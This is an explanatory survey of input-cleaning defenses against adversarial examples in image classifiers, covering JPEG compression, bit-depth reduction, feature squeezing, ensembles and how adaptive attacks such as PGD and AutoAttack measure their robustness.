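# Defenses that clean the input against adversarial examples, from JPEG compression to diffusion models

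## Adversarial examples, input cleaning and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Most work on defending classifiers changes how the network learns. Other defenses leave the network alone and add a step before it, called a cleaner, that transforms every incoming picture to try to remove the attacker's change. The cleaner can be JPEG compression or a diffusion model, which is a network that generates images by removing noise a little at a time. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much protection cleaners give, and much of the dispute is about how to measure it.

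### A panda and a budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel value of one photograph by 0.007 to fool GoogLeNet, a network trained to label photographs from the large ImageNet collection. That change is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. GoogLeNet classified the original photograph as a panda and the changed one as a gibbon, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts, though a person cannot see any difference between them.

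The size of the change was tiny, so its direction did the work. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the network's loss (its measure of error) with respect to each pixel value. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value makes the error grow, and they moved every value by epsilon in the harmful direction:

perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes a picture x to x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where y is the correct label and L is the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the method's success to networks behaving in a largely linear way. If a linear model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n while the change per pixel stays at ε, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has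 about 150,000 inputs.

Epsilon is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. It means little without a norm, which is the rule for measuring the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Computers store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with these numbers divided by 255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the full scale, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. This is the usual budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes on which researchers have tested most defenses. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public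 leaderboard of robust classifiers, set this budget for CIFAR-10, along with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an l2 budget of 0.5 allows either a shift of about 2.3 steps in every value or a shift of half the scale in just one. Shifting every value by the full 8/255 would give an l2 length of about 1.74.

Papers report perturbation sizes differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the l-infinity budget as 0.031, which is about 8/255. It normalizes l2 distances by the number of pixels, so its l2 value of 0.005 is not on the same scale as RobustBench's 0.5.

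All these budgets rest on the assumption that changes within them don't alter the true label, which is not quite true at 8/255. In a small study for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that roughly 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, which puts human performance near 90%. A defense could score 100% at this budget only by giving some pictures labels that people reject.

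Norm-bounded attacks are also a poor model of what a real attacker would do, since a real attacker doesn't have to keep changes within 8/255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend the setting. They argue that robustness to small bounded changes does not imply robustness to realistic ones, but that a system that fails the bounded test will almost certainly fail the realistic one too.

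### The defended pipeline and the attacker's knowledge

If f is the classifier and g is the cleaner, the defended pipeline that users interact with is f(g(x)), a single function from pictures to labels. The cleaner usually satisfies g(x) ≈ x, because large changes would spoil ordinary pictures. The attacker's budget, epsilon, applies only to the submitted picture, so g can then change that picture by far more than epsilon without violating the budget.

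A black-box attacker does not know the network's weights, but may be able to query the system and see its labels or probabilities, or may build adversarial examples against a similar network and hope that they transfer. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights, and the cleaner with all its settings. Evaluators normally assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with a principle from cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a key secret.

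Some cleaners draw random numbers each time they run. A white-box attacker then knows the distribution of the draws but not their values. Carlini and colleagues consider it fair to keep fresh randomness secret, since the defender can replace it at will and the attacker cannot extract it by querying. A fixed random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

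An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. This distinction matters a great deal for cleaners because an evaluator can have the full weights of the classifier f and still craft adversarial examples against f alone, passing them through the cleaner g only afterward. Such examples are not designed to get past the cleaner. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker unaware of the defense an "absolute bare-minimum" that in no way suggests the defense will withstand further attacks.

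### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones, and it is the basis of most white-box testing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts from a random point inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss at the current picture, moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Against a defended pipeline, the attack must use the loss of f(g(x)), so the gradient must also pass through the cleaner. If the cleaner has no usable gradient, attackers run it unchanged in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the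 backward pass (BPDA). If the cleaner is random, they average the gradient over many draws (EOT).

A network's measured robustness depends on the number of steps in the attack. At a budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

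Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so evaluators run an attack and measure the share of inputs still classified correctly, which gives an upper bound. A weak attack, or a strong one with badly chosen settings, makes the defense look better, so a reported robust accuracy should always come with the attack and budget used. Other methods prove a lower bound, but for ordinary networks it is often far below the true robust accuracy.

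PGD can fail without warning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but on one published model it was enough to make the attack work again.

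Their remedy was AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the model's scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the picture into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries. The defense fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

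This per-picture rule can give a lower accuracy than any single attack does. One network that Croce and Hein tested, by Xiao and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB did not break any pictures. The two PGD versions brought accuracy down to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. Square Attack does not use gradients, and the fact that it beat the attacks that do suggests that the gradients were misleading. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them.

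AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Most cleaners cannot appear on that leaderboard. Croce and colleagues excluded models whose gradients are zero, models that give random answers and models that run an optimization loop on each input, because they judged that no standard attack tests them reliably. Rounding pixels falls under the first exclusion, diffusion purifiers under the second, and some projections onto generative models under the third. AutoAttack does have a variant for random defenses. It averages 20 gradients per step and drops FAB, whose results lie so near the class boundary that a new random draw can undo them. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimal test, so readers judging a cleaner's robustness need to know who designed the adaptive attack and how hard they tried.

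### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Adversarial training is the benchmark for defenses that clean the input. It perturbs each batch of training images with PGD and trains the network on the results, so that the weights minimize the loss at the worst perturbation found. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images this way, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, using 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

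The highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), is 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached it by taking an adversarially trained network that scored 73.71% and adding an operator that blocks small variations in its internal features. The operator passes back a gradient of zero for the values it blocks, which can hamper the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, so 73.71% is the safer figure for adversarial training itself. Bunzel also found that the clean accuracy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 is on average about 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

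### Why cleaning might work

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave an early version of the idea behind cleaning. They compared trained classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works well on naturally occurring data but fails at points that are improbable under the data distribution. On this view, an adversarial example lies outside the region where ordinary pictures fall, because no camera would have produced its exact pattern of small changes. If g can move the picture back into that region, f again receives the kind of input it was trained on and should again output "panda". Cleaning with a generative model, a network that has learned what the data look like, is called purification.

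The hypothesis assumes that successful adversarial examples lie off the distribution and that the ordinary picture nearby has the right label. Neither assumption is certain. The linear explanation of adversarial examples depends on the classifier's weights and the number of inputs, and it would also hold for ordinary-looking pictures. An attacker who knows the cleaning function g can also search within the budget for pictures that g moves to the wrong place. And if an attack changes a picture enough that people label it differently, moving it to the nearest natural image would probably keep the new label, so the attack would still succeed.

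Input cleaning doesn't require retraining the classifier, so a cleaner can go in front of a network that is already in service or too expensive to train again. The same cleaner can in principle protect several classifiers. But it also runs on inputs that nobody attacked, and any harm it does to them lowers clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and mistakes under attack have minor consequences.

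The main families of cleaner, in rough order of appearance:

- JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction (2016–2017) throw away fine detail in the pixel values.
- MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN (2017–2018) replace the picture with a similar one that fits a learned model of the training images.
- Thermometer encoding (2018) turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones.
- Random resizing, total variation minimization and image quilting (2018) rescale the picture at random, smooth it, or rebuild it from patches of clean images.
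- Energy-based and score-based purification (2020–2021) takes many small steps toward images that a learned model finds more probable.
- Denoising followed by a vote (from 2020) adds noise to many copies, cleans each one and returns the most common label, with a provable guarantee.
- Diffusion purification (from 2022) adds a chosen amount of noise and lets a diffusion model remove it.
- Cleaners for vision-language models, web agents and audio detectors carry the same methods beyond image classification.

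## Treat the cleaner and the classifier as one target

Adversarial examples made against the classifier f alone are a poor test of a cleaner g, because an adaptive attacker has no reason to use them. The defended pipeline f(g(x)) is itself a classifier, and the attacker can search for adversarial examples against it just as they would against f.

Let B(x, ε) be the set of all pictures within the budget of x. The pipeline is robust at x only if the classifier f returns the correct label on every picture that the cleaner g produces from B(x, ε). Removing the perturbation that fooled f establishes this for only one picture in the set, and the attacker can choose any other. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry, because a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

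Attacking the whole pipeline is much like attacking the classifier alone. By the chain rule, the gradient of the pipeline's loss at x is the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x), multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the cleaner g (the table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes). If g is smooth, ordinary backpropagation computes this product, and Athalye and colleagues note that this is often enough to defeat the defense. Adding a fixed step before a vulnerable network makes a slightly longer network, and there is no general reason to expect that network to be safe.

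### An example with four pixels

Suppose a picture has four pixels and the classifier computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

and answers "panda" when the score is above some threshold. The cleaner replaces pixels 1 and 2 with their average, and pixels 3 and 4 with theirs. Take a panda picture in which x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, so that averaging leaves it unchanged, and let its score be 3.5ε above the threshold.

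The best attack on the bare classifier lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight. This lowers the score by (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)ε = 6ε, which is more than enough to change the answer. When the same picture goes through the cleaner, the changes to pixels 1 and 2 cancel, because one went down and the other went up. Only the changes to pixels 3 and 4 remain, so the score drops by 3ε and the answer is still "panda".

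An attacker who knows about the averaging works out the score of the whole pipeline:

s(g(x)) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5x₃ + 1.5x₄

Every weight is now positive, so the best attack lowers all four pixels by ε. Averaging leaves a uniform shift unchanged, so the score drops by 4ε.

| Perturbation | What reaches the classifier | Change in score | Distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε(−1, +1, −1, −1), no cleaner | ε(−1, +1, −1, −1) | −6ε | −2.5ε, fooled |
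| ε(−1, +1, −1, −1), cleaner on | ε(0, 0, −1, −1) | −3ε | +0.5ε, correct |
| ε(−1, −1, −1, −1), cleaner on | ε(−1, −1, −1, −1) | −4ε | −0.5ε, fooled |

So the defense passes the old attack and fails the adaptive one, at the same budget and on the same picture.

Averaging cuts the worst possible shift from 6ε to 4ε, so a picture with a margin of 5ε would be safe with the cleaner and unsafe without it. An evaluator who used only the old attack would have measured a fall from 6ε to 3ε and overstated the gain. All of the real gain comes from pixels 1 and 2, whose weights have opposite signs. The attacker no longer gains by pushing them in opposite directions, but averaging also removes any difference between them that the classifier could have used. If that difference were all that separated two kinds of picture, the pipeline would confuse them even without an attacker.

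### Blurring and projection on real networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran this experiment on a trained network, using a 3 by 3 averaging filter proposed by Li and Li as the cleaner. They first attacked the classifier alone, with an optimizer that looks for the smallest l2 change that yields a chosen wrong label. Blurring undid 80% of these attacks, and an attacker who ignored the blur had to triple the distortion for the examples to survive it. But averaging every 3 by 3 region is the same as adding one convolutional layer to the start of the network, so they then attacked F(blur(x)) directly. On average, this took no more distortion than attacking the classifier with no defense.

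They also tested a linear version of purification that Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which a set of images varies most, and keeps only the first few. On MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner projected each digit onto those directions, mapped it back to pixels and trained a convolutional network on the result. The network kept 99% accuracy with 25 or more of the 784 possible components, but it was no more robust than an ordinary one because the attacker found perturbations within the remaining directions.

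A related result is some evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie away from ordinary data. Feinman and colleagues built a detector that scores how typical a picture is by comparing the network's internal features with those of training pictures. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals they came from. This scoring rule is cruder than a modern generative model, so the result doesn't rule out purification, but it does show that a picture can score as typical and still be misclassified.

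### Limits of the one-target argument

Nothing above proves that a cleaner cannot help. If a cleaner replaces every picture with the same grey square, the pipeline gives the same answer whatever the attacker does. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the pipeline's clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. Robustness alone is easy to get, so a cleaner should be judged by how much accuracy it keeps.

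Measuring how much g shrinks the perturbation doesn't show whether the classifier has become harder to fool. A cleaner that halves every pixel value halves the perturbation, but it also halves the differences between a picture of a panda and one of a gibbon, so a classifier adapted to the darker pictures would be just as easy to fool. To help, the cleaner has to remove more of what the attacker can use than of what the classifier relies on.

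Removing too much can cause errors that robust accuracy doesn't measure. A model that is insensitive to small changes may keep its original prediction after a change that alters what the picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that networks trained to resist larger perturbations are more vulnerable to this error. A network trained against PGD at a budget of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on label-changing perturbations of 0.3 or more. One model with a provable guarantee matched the new labels people gave such pictures only 63% of the time.

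Some cleaners do limit what an attacker can do, as the averaging did. Adding random noise can even make it possible to prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the answer, whatever the attacker knows. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the weakness of learned cleaners partly to their training data, which consists of attacks computed without the cleaner in place. Training the cleaner on attacks against the whole pipeline significantly improved its white-box robustness. But this is adversarial training applied to g, so the gain may come more from the training than from the cleaning.

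A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defense works, because the attack may be badly built. One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner studied switches off random units inside the network and flags inputs whose output varies from run to run. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from their first white-box attack, because the attack's loss values ranged too widely for the optimizer. When they replaced the loss with the sum of the losses over many fixed random draws, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Because of the randomness, the attack on CIFAR-10 still needed about five times the usual distortion, though people could not see the change.

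Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each one substantially below what had been claimed, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. For seven of them, one improvement on the original evaluation was to attack the full defense, or a function close to it, including the pre-processing wherever possible. They conclude that claims about a defense need to be tested with a strong adaptive attack, but not that the underlying techniques are worthless.

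### Attackers who do not know about the cleaner

Many real attackers will know nothing about the cleaner and will submit adversarial examples made against some public network. Cleaners do well in this setting. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that simple filters placed before the classifier raised top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) under every attack tested, with gains from 10% to 89%. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, says that defenses against past attacks can be the more convenient choice in some applications. If attacks are rare and unskilled, a filter that takes little compute and stops most of them may be worth having.

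Recent evidence from a deployed system also suggests that secrecy helps somewhat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Magika, whose model reads only selected bytes of each file. The experiment assumed that the defender had released one model but was running another that read bytes at different, secret positions. Attacks built on the released model transferred to the secret one far less often. But they succeeded nearly 100% of the time once the attacker changed more of the file than the defender had allowed for in training.

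Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in a 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They later regretted not stating this purpose, because other authors cited the paper to support the weak test.

An attacker who knows only the type of defense in place can build their own copy of it. Carlini and Wagner tested this against a network that Grosse and colleagues had trained to assign adversarial examples to a separate class. They gave half of the MNIST training set to the attacker and the other half to the defender. Examples computed on the attacker's copy fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. The attack needed a distortion of 5.1 to reach the same success rate against an undefended network in the same setting.

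An attacker who can submit queries does not need to know that a cleaner exists. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label. It starts with an image changed so much that it is already misclassified, then reduces the change step by step while keeping the label wrong. Every label comes from f(g(x)), so the attack automatically accounts for the cleaner. However, Carlini and colleagues write that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual, and that random defenses make current gradient-free attacks fail. A service that limits queries and keeps its cleaner private is therefore harder to attack.

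An obstacle of this kind can be useful, but a paper should not report it as robustness. Accuracy measured against attackers who don't know about the cleaner reflects only current attacks built on a different model. It can collapse once the cleaner leaks, an attacker guesses it, or attackers routinely include common filters in their optimization. Attackers already account for random defenses this way, using expectation over transformation.

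### Ensembles of weak defenses

If one cleaner stops some attacks and another stops others, combining them might stop most. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three combined defenses in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They drew 100 pictures at random from each test set and, for those classified correctly, measured the l2 distortion an attacker needs.

The first was feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, which combines two cleaners. One rounds colours to a few levels to remove small changes to many pixels, and the other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood to remove large changes to a few pixels. The classifier runs on the original picture and on both cleaned versions, and the system flags the picture if the three sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Xu and colleagues had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who didn't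 know about the defense. He and colleagues ran an optimizer on the original and median-filtered branches together. They left rounding out of the gradient because it has no useful gradient, but included it when they checked the threshold. The attack succeeded on every picture.

The specialists+1 defense, by Abbasi and Gagné, uses one classifier that covers all classes and many others that each cover only some of them, on the theory that no attack can fool them all at once. Warren He and colleagues attacked it using the sum of the losses of the general classifier and every specialist that included the target class. These classifiers all gave the resulting images the same wrong label.

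Their third ensemble joined three separately published detectors, by Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues, and rejected a picture if any of the three objected. To attack it, He and colleagues folded the classifier and the detectors into one network with an extra class. The score of the extra class is

(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

where F(x)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i and D(x) is the highest of the three detector scores, positive when a detector objects. The extra class then wins exactly when some detector objects. Any standard attack that aims at one of the ordinary classes has to fool the classifier and all the detectors together.

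| Combined defense | Dataset | Distortion with no defense | With the strongest part alone | With the full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

Combining defenses raised the required distortion in some cases, but He and colleagues judged the increases small. On CIFAR-10, the feature squeezing combination was easier to beat than rounding alone, probably because the attack on rounding alone was poor. A picture that keeps all three answers close together and wrong will nearly always beat rounding by itself, so the combination should be at least about as hard to beat. The attack on rounding optimized against a network without the rounding step and relied on happening to find pictures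 that were still misclassified once rounded. So 0.945 probably overstates how well rounding worked.

He et al. suggest that ensembles work less well than expected because adversarial examples transfer between their members. Of the examples built against Gong's detector, 96% also fooled Feinman's, but only 21% of those built against Feinman's fooled Gong's, so transfer explains at most part of the result. The simpler explanation is that the attacker doesn't need transfer, because the ensemble is one function and they can optimize against all of it.

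*ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite, that many diverse transformations can complement each other, though it agrees that two or three are too few to cover every attack. Its ensemble is a set of classifiers that vote, each trained on pictures altered by one particular transformation. He and colleagues did not test a large set of varied transformations, so their experiments do not refute this argument. But an ensemble with many members is still a single target, and counting how many old attacks each member stops doesn't measure how well the ensemble withstands an attack on the combined vote.

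### Detecting and cleaning are about equally hard

Feature squeezing uses its cleaners to reject suspicious images rather than label them correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, given unlimited computing time, a defense that rejects adversarial examples within some perturbation budget can be converted into one that labels them correctly within half that budget.

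A detector is robust at x up to ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the picture. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never rejects anything. The classifier runs the detector on its input and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that picture.

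If the attacker moves x by at most ε/2, the search always finds something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked picture, and so at most ε from x. Within that distance, every picture the detector accepts gets the right label. The search acts as an ideal cleaner that moves each suspicious input to the nearest region the detector accepts, but it is far too slow to use because it has to solve a hard optimization problem for each picture.

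Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. However, the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

This gives readers of detection papers a quick plausibility check. Subtracting the error rate on clean pictures, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate from 100% gives a cautious estimate of the claimed robust accuracy at ε, which readers can compare with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% for a CIFAR-10 detector at an l2 budget of 2.9, but the best classifier at 1.45 reached 30%. Xu and colleagues claimed at least 67% for feature squeezing on ImageNet at an l2 budget of 1.0, against 54% for the best classifier at 0.5. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier more robust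 than any then known, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

The check can cast doubt on a claim but cannot confirm one. A detector by Roth and colleagues passed it, claiming 66% at 8/255 against 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, though Tramèr and colleagues had already broken that detector in 2020. The check also assumes that a slow classifier is no easier to make robust than a fast one. Tramèr offers evidence for this but no proof, mainly that robustness seems to be limited more by training data than by computing power. The theorem also needs a true distance between pictures, so it does not cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto the image.

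## Testing JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction

JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are among the oldest and least compute-intensive cleaners. Both discard detail that people barely notice, which is also what an adversarial perturbation consists of. Both also rely on rounding, which gives an attacker no useful gradient. The early evaluations either left the cleaner out of the attack or failed to get a gradient through it.

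### How JPEG removes a small change

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, break JPEG into four steps:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Store the colour channels at a lower resolution, since the eye is less sensitive to colour detail.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as the weights of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine.
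4. Divide each weight by an entry in a quantization table and round the result to a whole number. The entries are larger for finer patterns, and they all grow as the user lowers the quality setting.

Decompression multiplies the whole numbers by the same table entries and reverses the other steps.

Step 4, quantization, removes most of the adversarial perturbation. Steps 1 and 3 remove almost nothing because they are reversible apart from small rounding errors. Step 2 also discards colour detail, although *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) describes quantization as the only step that loses information, apart from colour conversion. Das and colleagues saw a possible sign of this colour loss on CIFAR-10 when they attacked with DeepFool, which looks for a minimal change by stepping toward the nearest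 class boundary. Compression at quality 100 undid much of the attack, even though it rounds very little. They guessed that DeepFool mostly changes the colour channels, which JPEG shrinks at every quality setting.

The first three steps are linear, so a gradient passes through them exactly. Rounding is flat except at its thresholds, where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation through the whole pipeline then returns a zero gradient for every pixel.

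Whether a perturbation survives JPEG's rounding depends on its shape as well as its size. Suppose a greyscale block contains none of some fine pattern, the table entry for that pattern is 40, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Any change of less than 20 to the pattern's weight rounds to zero. If the attacker changes all 64 pixels by 8 levels and the change spreads evenly over the 64 patterns, each weight moves by 8, and JPEG removes the change to this pattern. But the attacker can also raise or lower each pixel by 8 levels according to the sign of this pattern, which for most patterns moves the weight by 50 to 60. Dividing by 40 and rounding gives 1, so the decompressed block contains the pattern at a weight of 40, and most of the perturbation survives. An attacker who doesn't account for JPEG has no reason to choose the second perturbation.

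### How rounding pixel values removes a small change

Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values directly. To keep i bits, it multiplies each value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1.

Reducing pixels to 2 bits leaves only the levels 0, 85, 170 and 255, with thresholds at 42.5, 127.5 and 212.5. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 levels, a pixel at 60 always becomes 85. A pixel at 42 normally becomes 0, but raising it to 43 makes it 85. The attacker can push any value from 35 to 50 across the first threshold. Each of the three thresholds has 16 such values, so if pixel values are uniformly distributed, the attacker can flip 48 out of 256, or about 19%.

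Few pixels flip, but each flip is more than ten times the size of the budget. If a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and the attacker wants to raise a pixel, 24 of the 256 possible values can cross a threshold upward, and each of those gains 85 levels. The average gain is 24 × 85 / 256, or just under 8 levels, compared with about 8 without the rounding. On a linear classifier with uniformly distributed pixel values, rounding therefore leaves the attacker about as strong as before but concentrates the damage in fewer pixels.

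Pixel values in real pictures are not spread evenly, which can help the defender. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are almost black or almost white, so few of them lie near the single threshold of 1-bit rounding. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) list accuracies for attacks computed without the cleaner. The l-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's optimizer cut MNIST accuracy to 0%, and 1-bit rounding restored it to 100%. The version that changes a few pixels by a large amount also cut accuracy to 0%, and it stayed there after rounding.

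Colour pictures need more levels to stay recognizable, so bit-depth reduction protects them less. At 4 bits, the levels are 17 apart, and an attacker with a budget of 8 can make 240 of the 256 possible pixel values round to a different level.

### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu and colleagues hypothesized that standard colour depths contain more detail than the classifier needs, and that removing the excess would leave an attacker fewer opportunities. They used 1 bit for MNIST and 4 or 5 bits per colour channel for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

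The benefit of bit-depth reduction depends strongly on the attack. Sharad and colleagues reported that 4-bit rounding lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.84% to 93.11%, but raised average accuracy against eleven attacks that ignored the rounding from 2.27% to 44.82%. With rounding, accuracy was 84% against the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack. Against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, rounding raised accuracy only from 15% to 21%.

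According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Xu and colleagues acknowledged that squeezing was not a reliable defense by itself and concentrated on detection instead. Their detector adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing, and flags the picture if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the original scores 93% gibbon and 5% panda, and the squeezed version scores 10% gibbon and 88% panda, the sum is 0.83 + 0.83 = 1.66 out of a possible 2. Their follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection rates of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes a variant by Liang and colleagues that sets the strength of the squeezing from the picture's entropy and flags the picture only if its label changes.

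Xu and colleagues conceded that an attacker who knew the squeezers might get past the detector, as He and colleagues' attack did.

### What the first JPEG evaluations measured

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the adversarial images at JPEG quality 75. Compression recovered most of the lost accuracy for perturbations of size 1/255 and much less for larger ones. They warned that JPEG was "far from a solution" because even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

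They also tested whether any change of the same size would help as much. They took the change that JPEG made to each picture, shuffled it randomly across the pixels and added it to the adversarial picture. Accuracy at 1/255 fell from 23% to 7%, whereas real JPEG had raised it to 48%. JPEG's benefit therefore came from the structure of what it removes, though they could not explain why it worked on small perturbations.

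Das and colleagues tried to compress pictures more heavily without losing accuracy on clean ones. They retrained a small CIFAR-10 network on compressed pictures at each of nine quality settings from 100 down to 20, which produced nine networks. Each network classified every picture at all nine settings, giving 81 votes per picture. Voting raised clean accuracy slightly, from 82.88% to 83.19%.

In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) reduced the ensemble to four networks with one vote each. They also randomized the compression, choosing a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each 8 by 8 block. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, SHIELD lowered clean accuracy from 75.59% to 72.11%.

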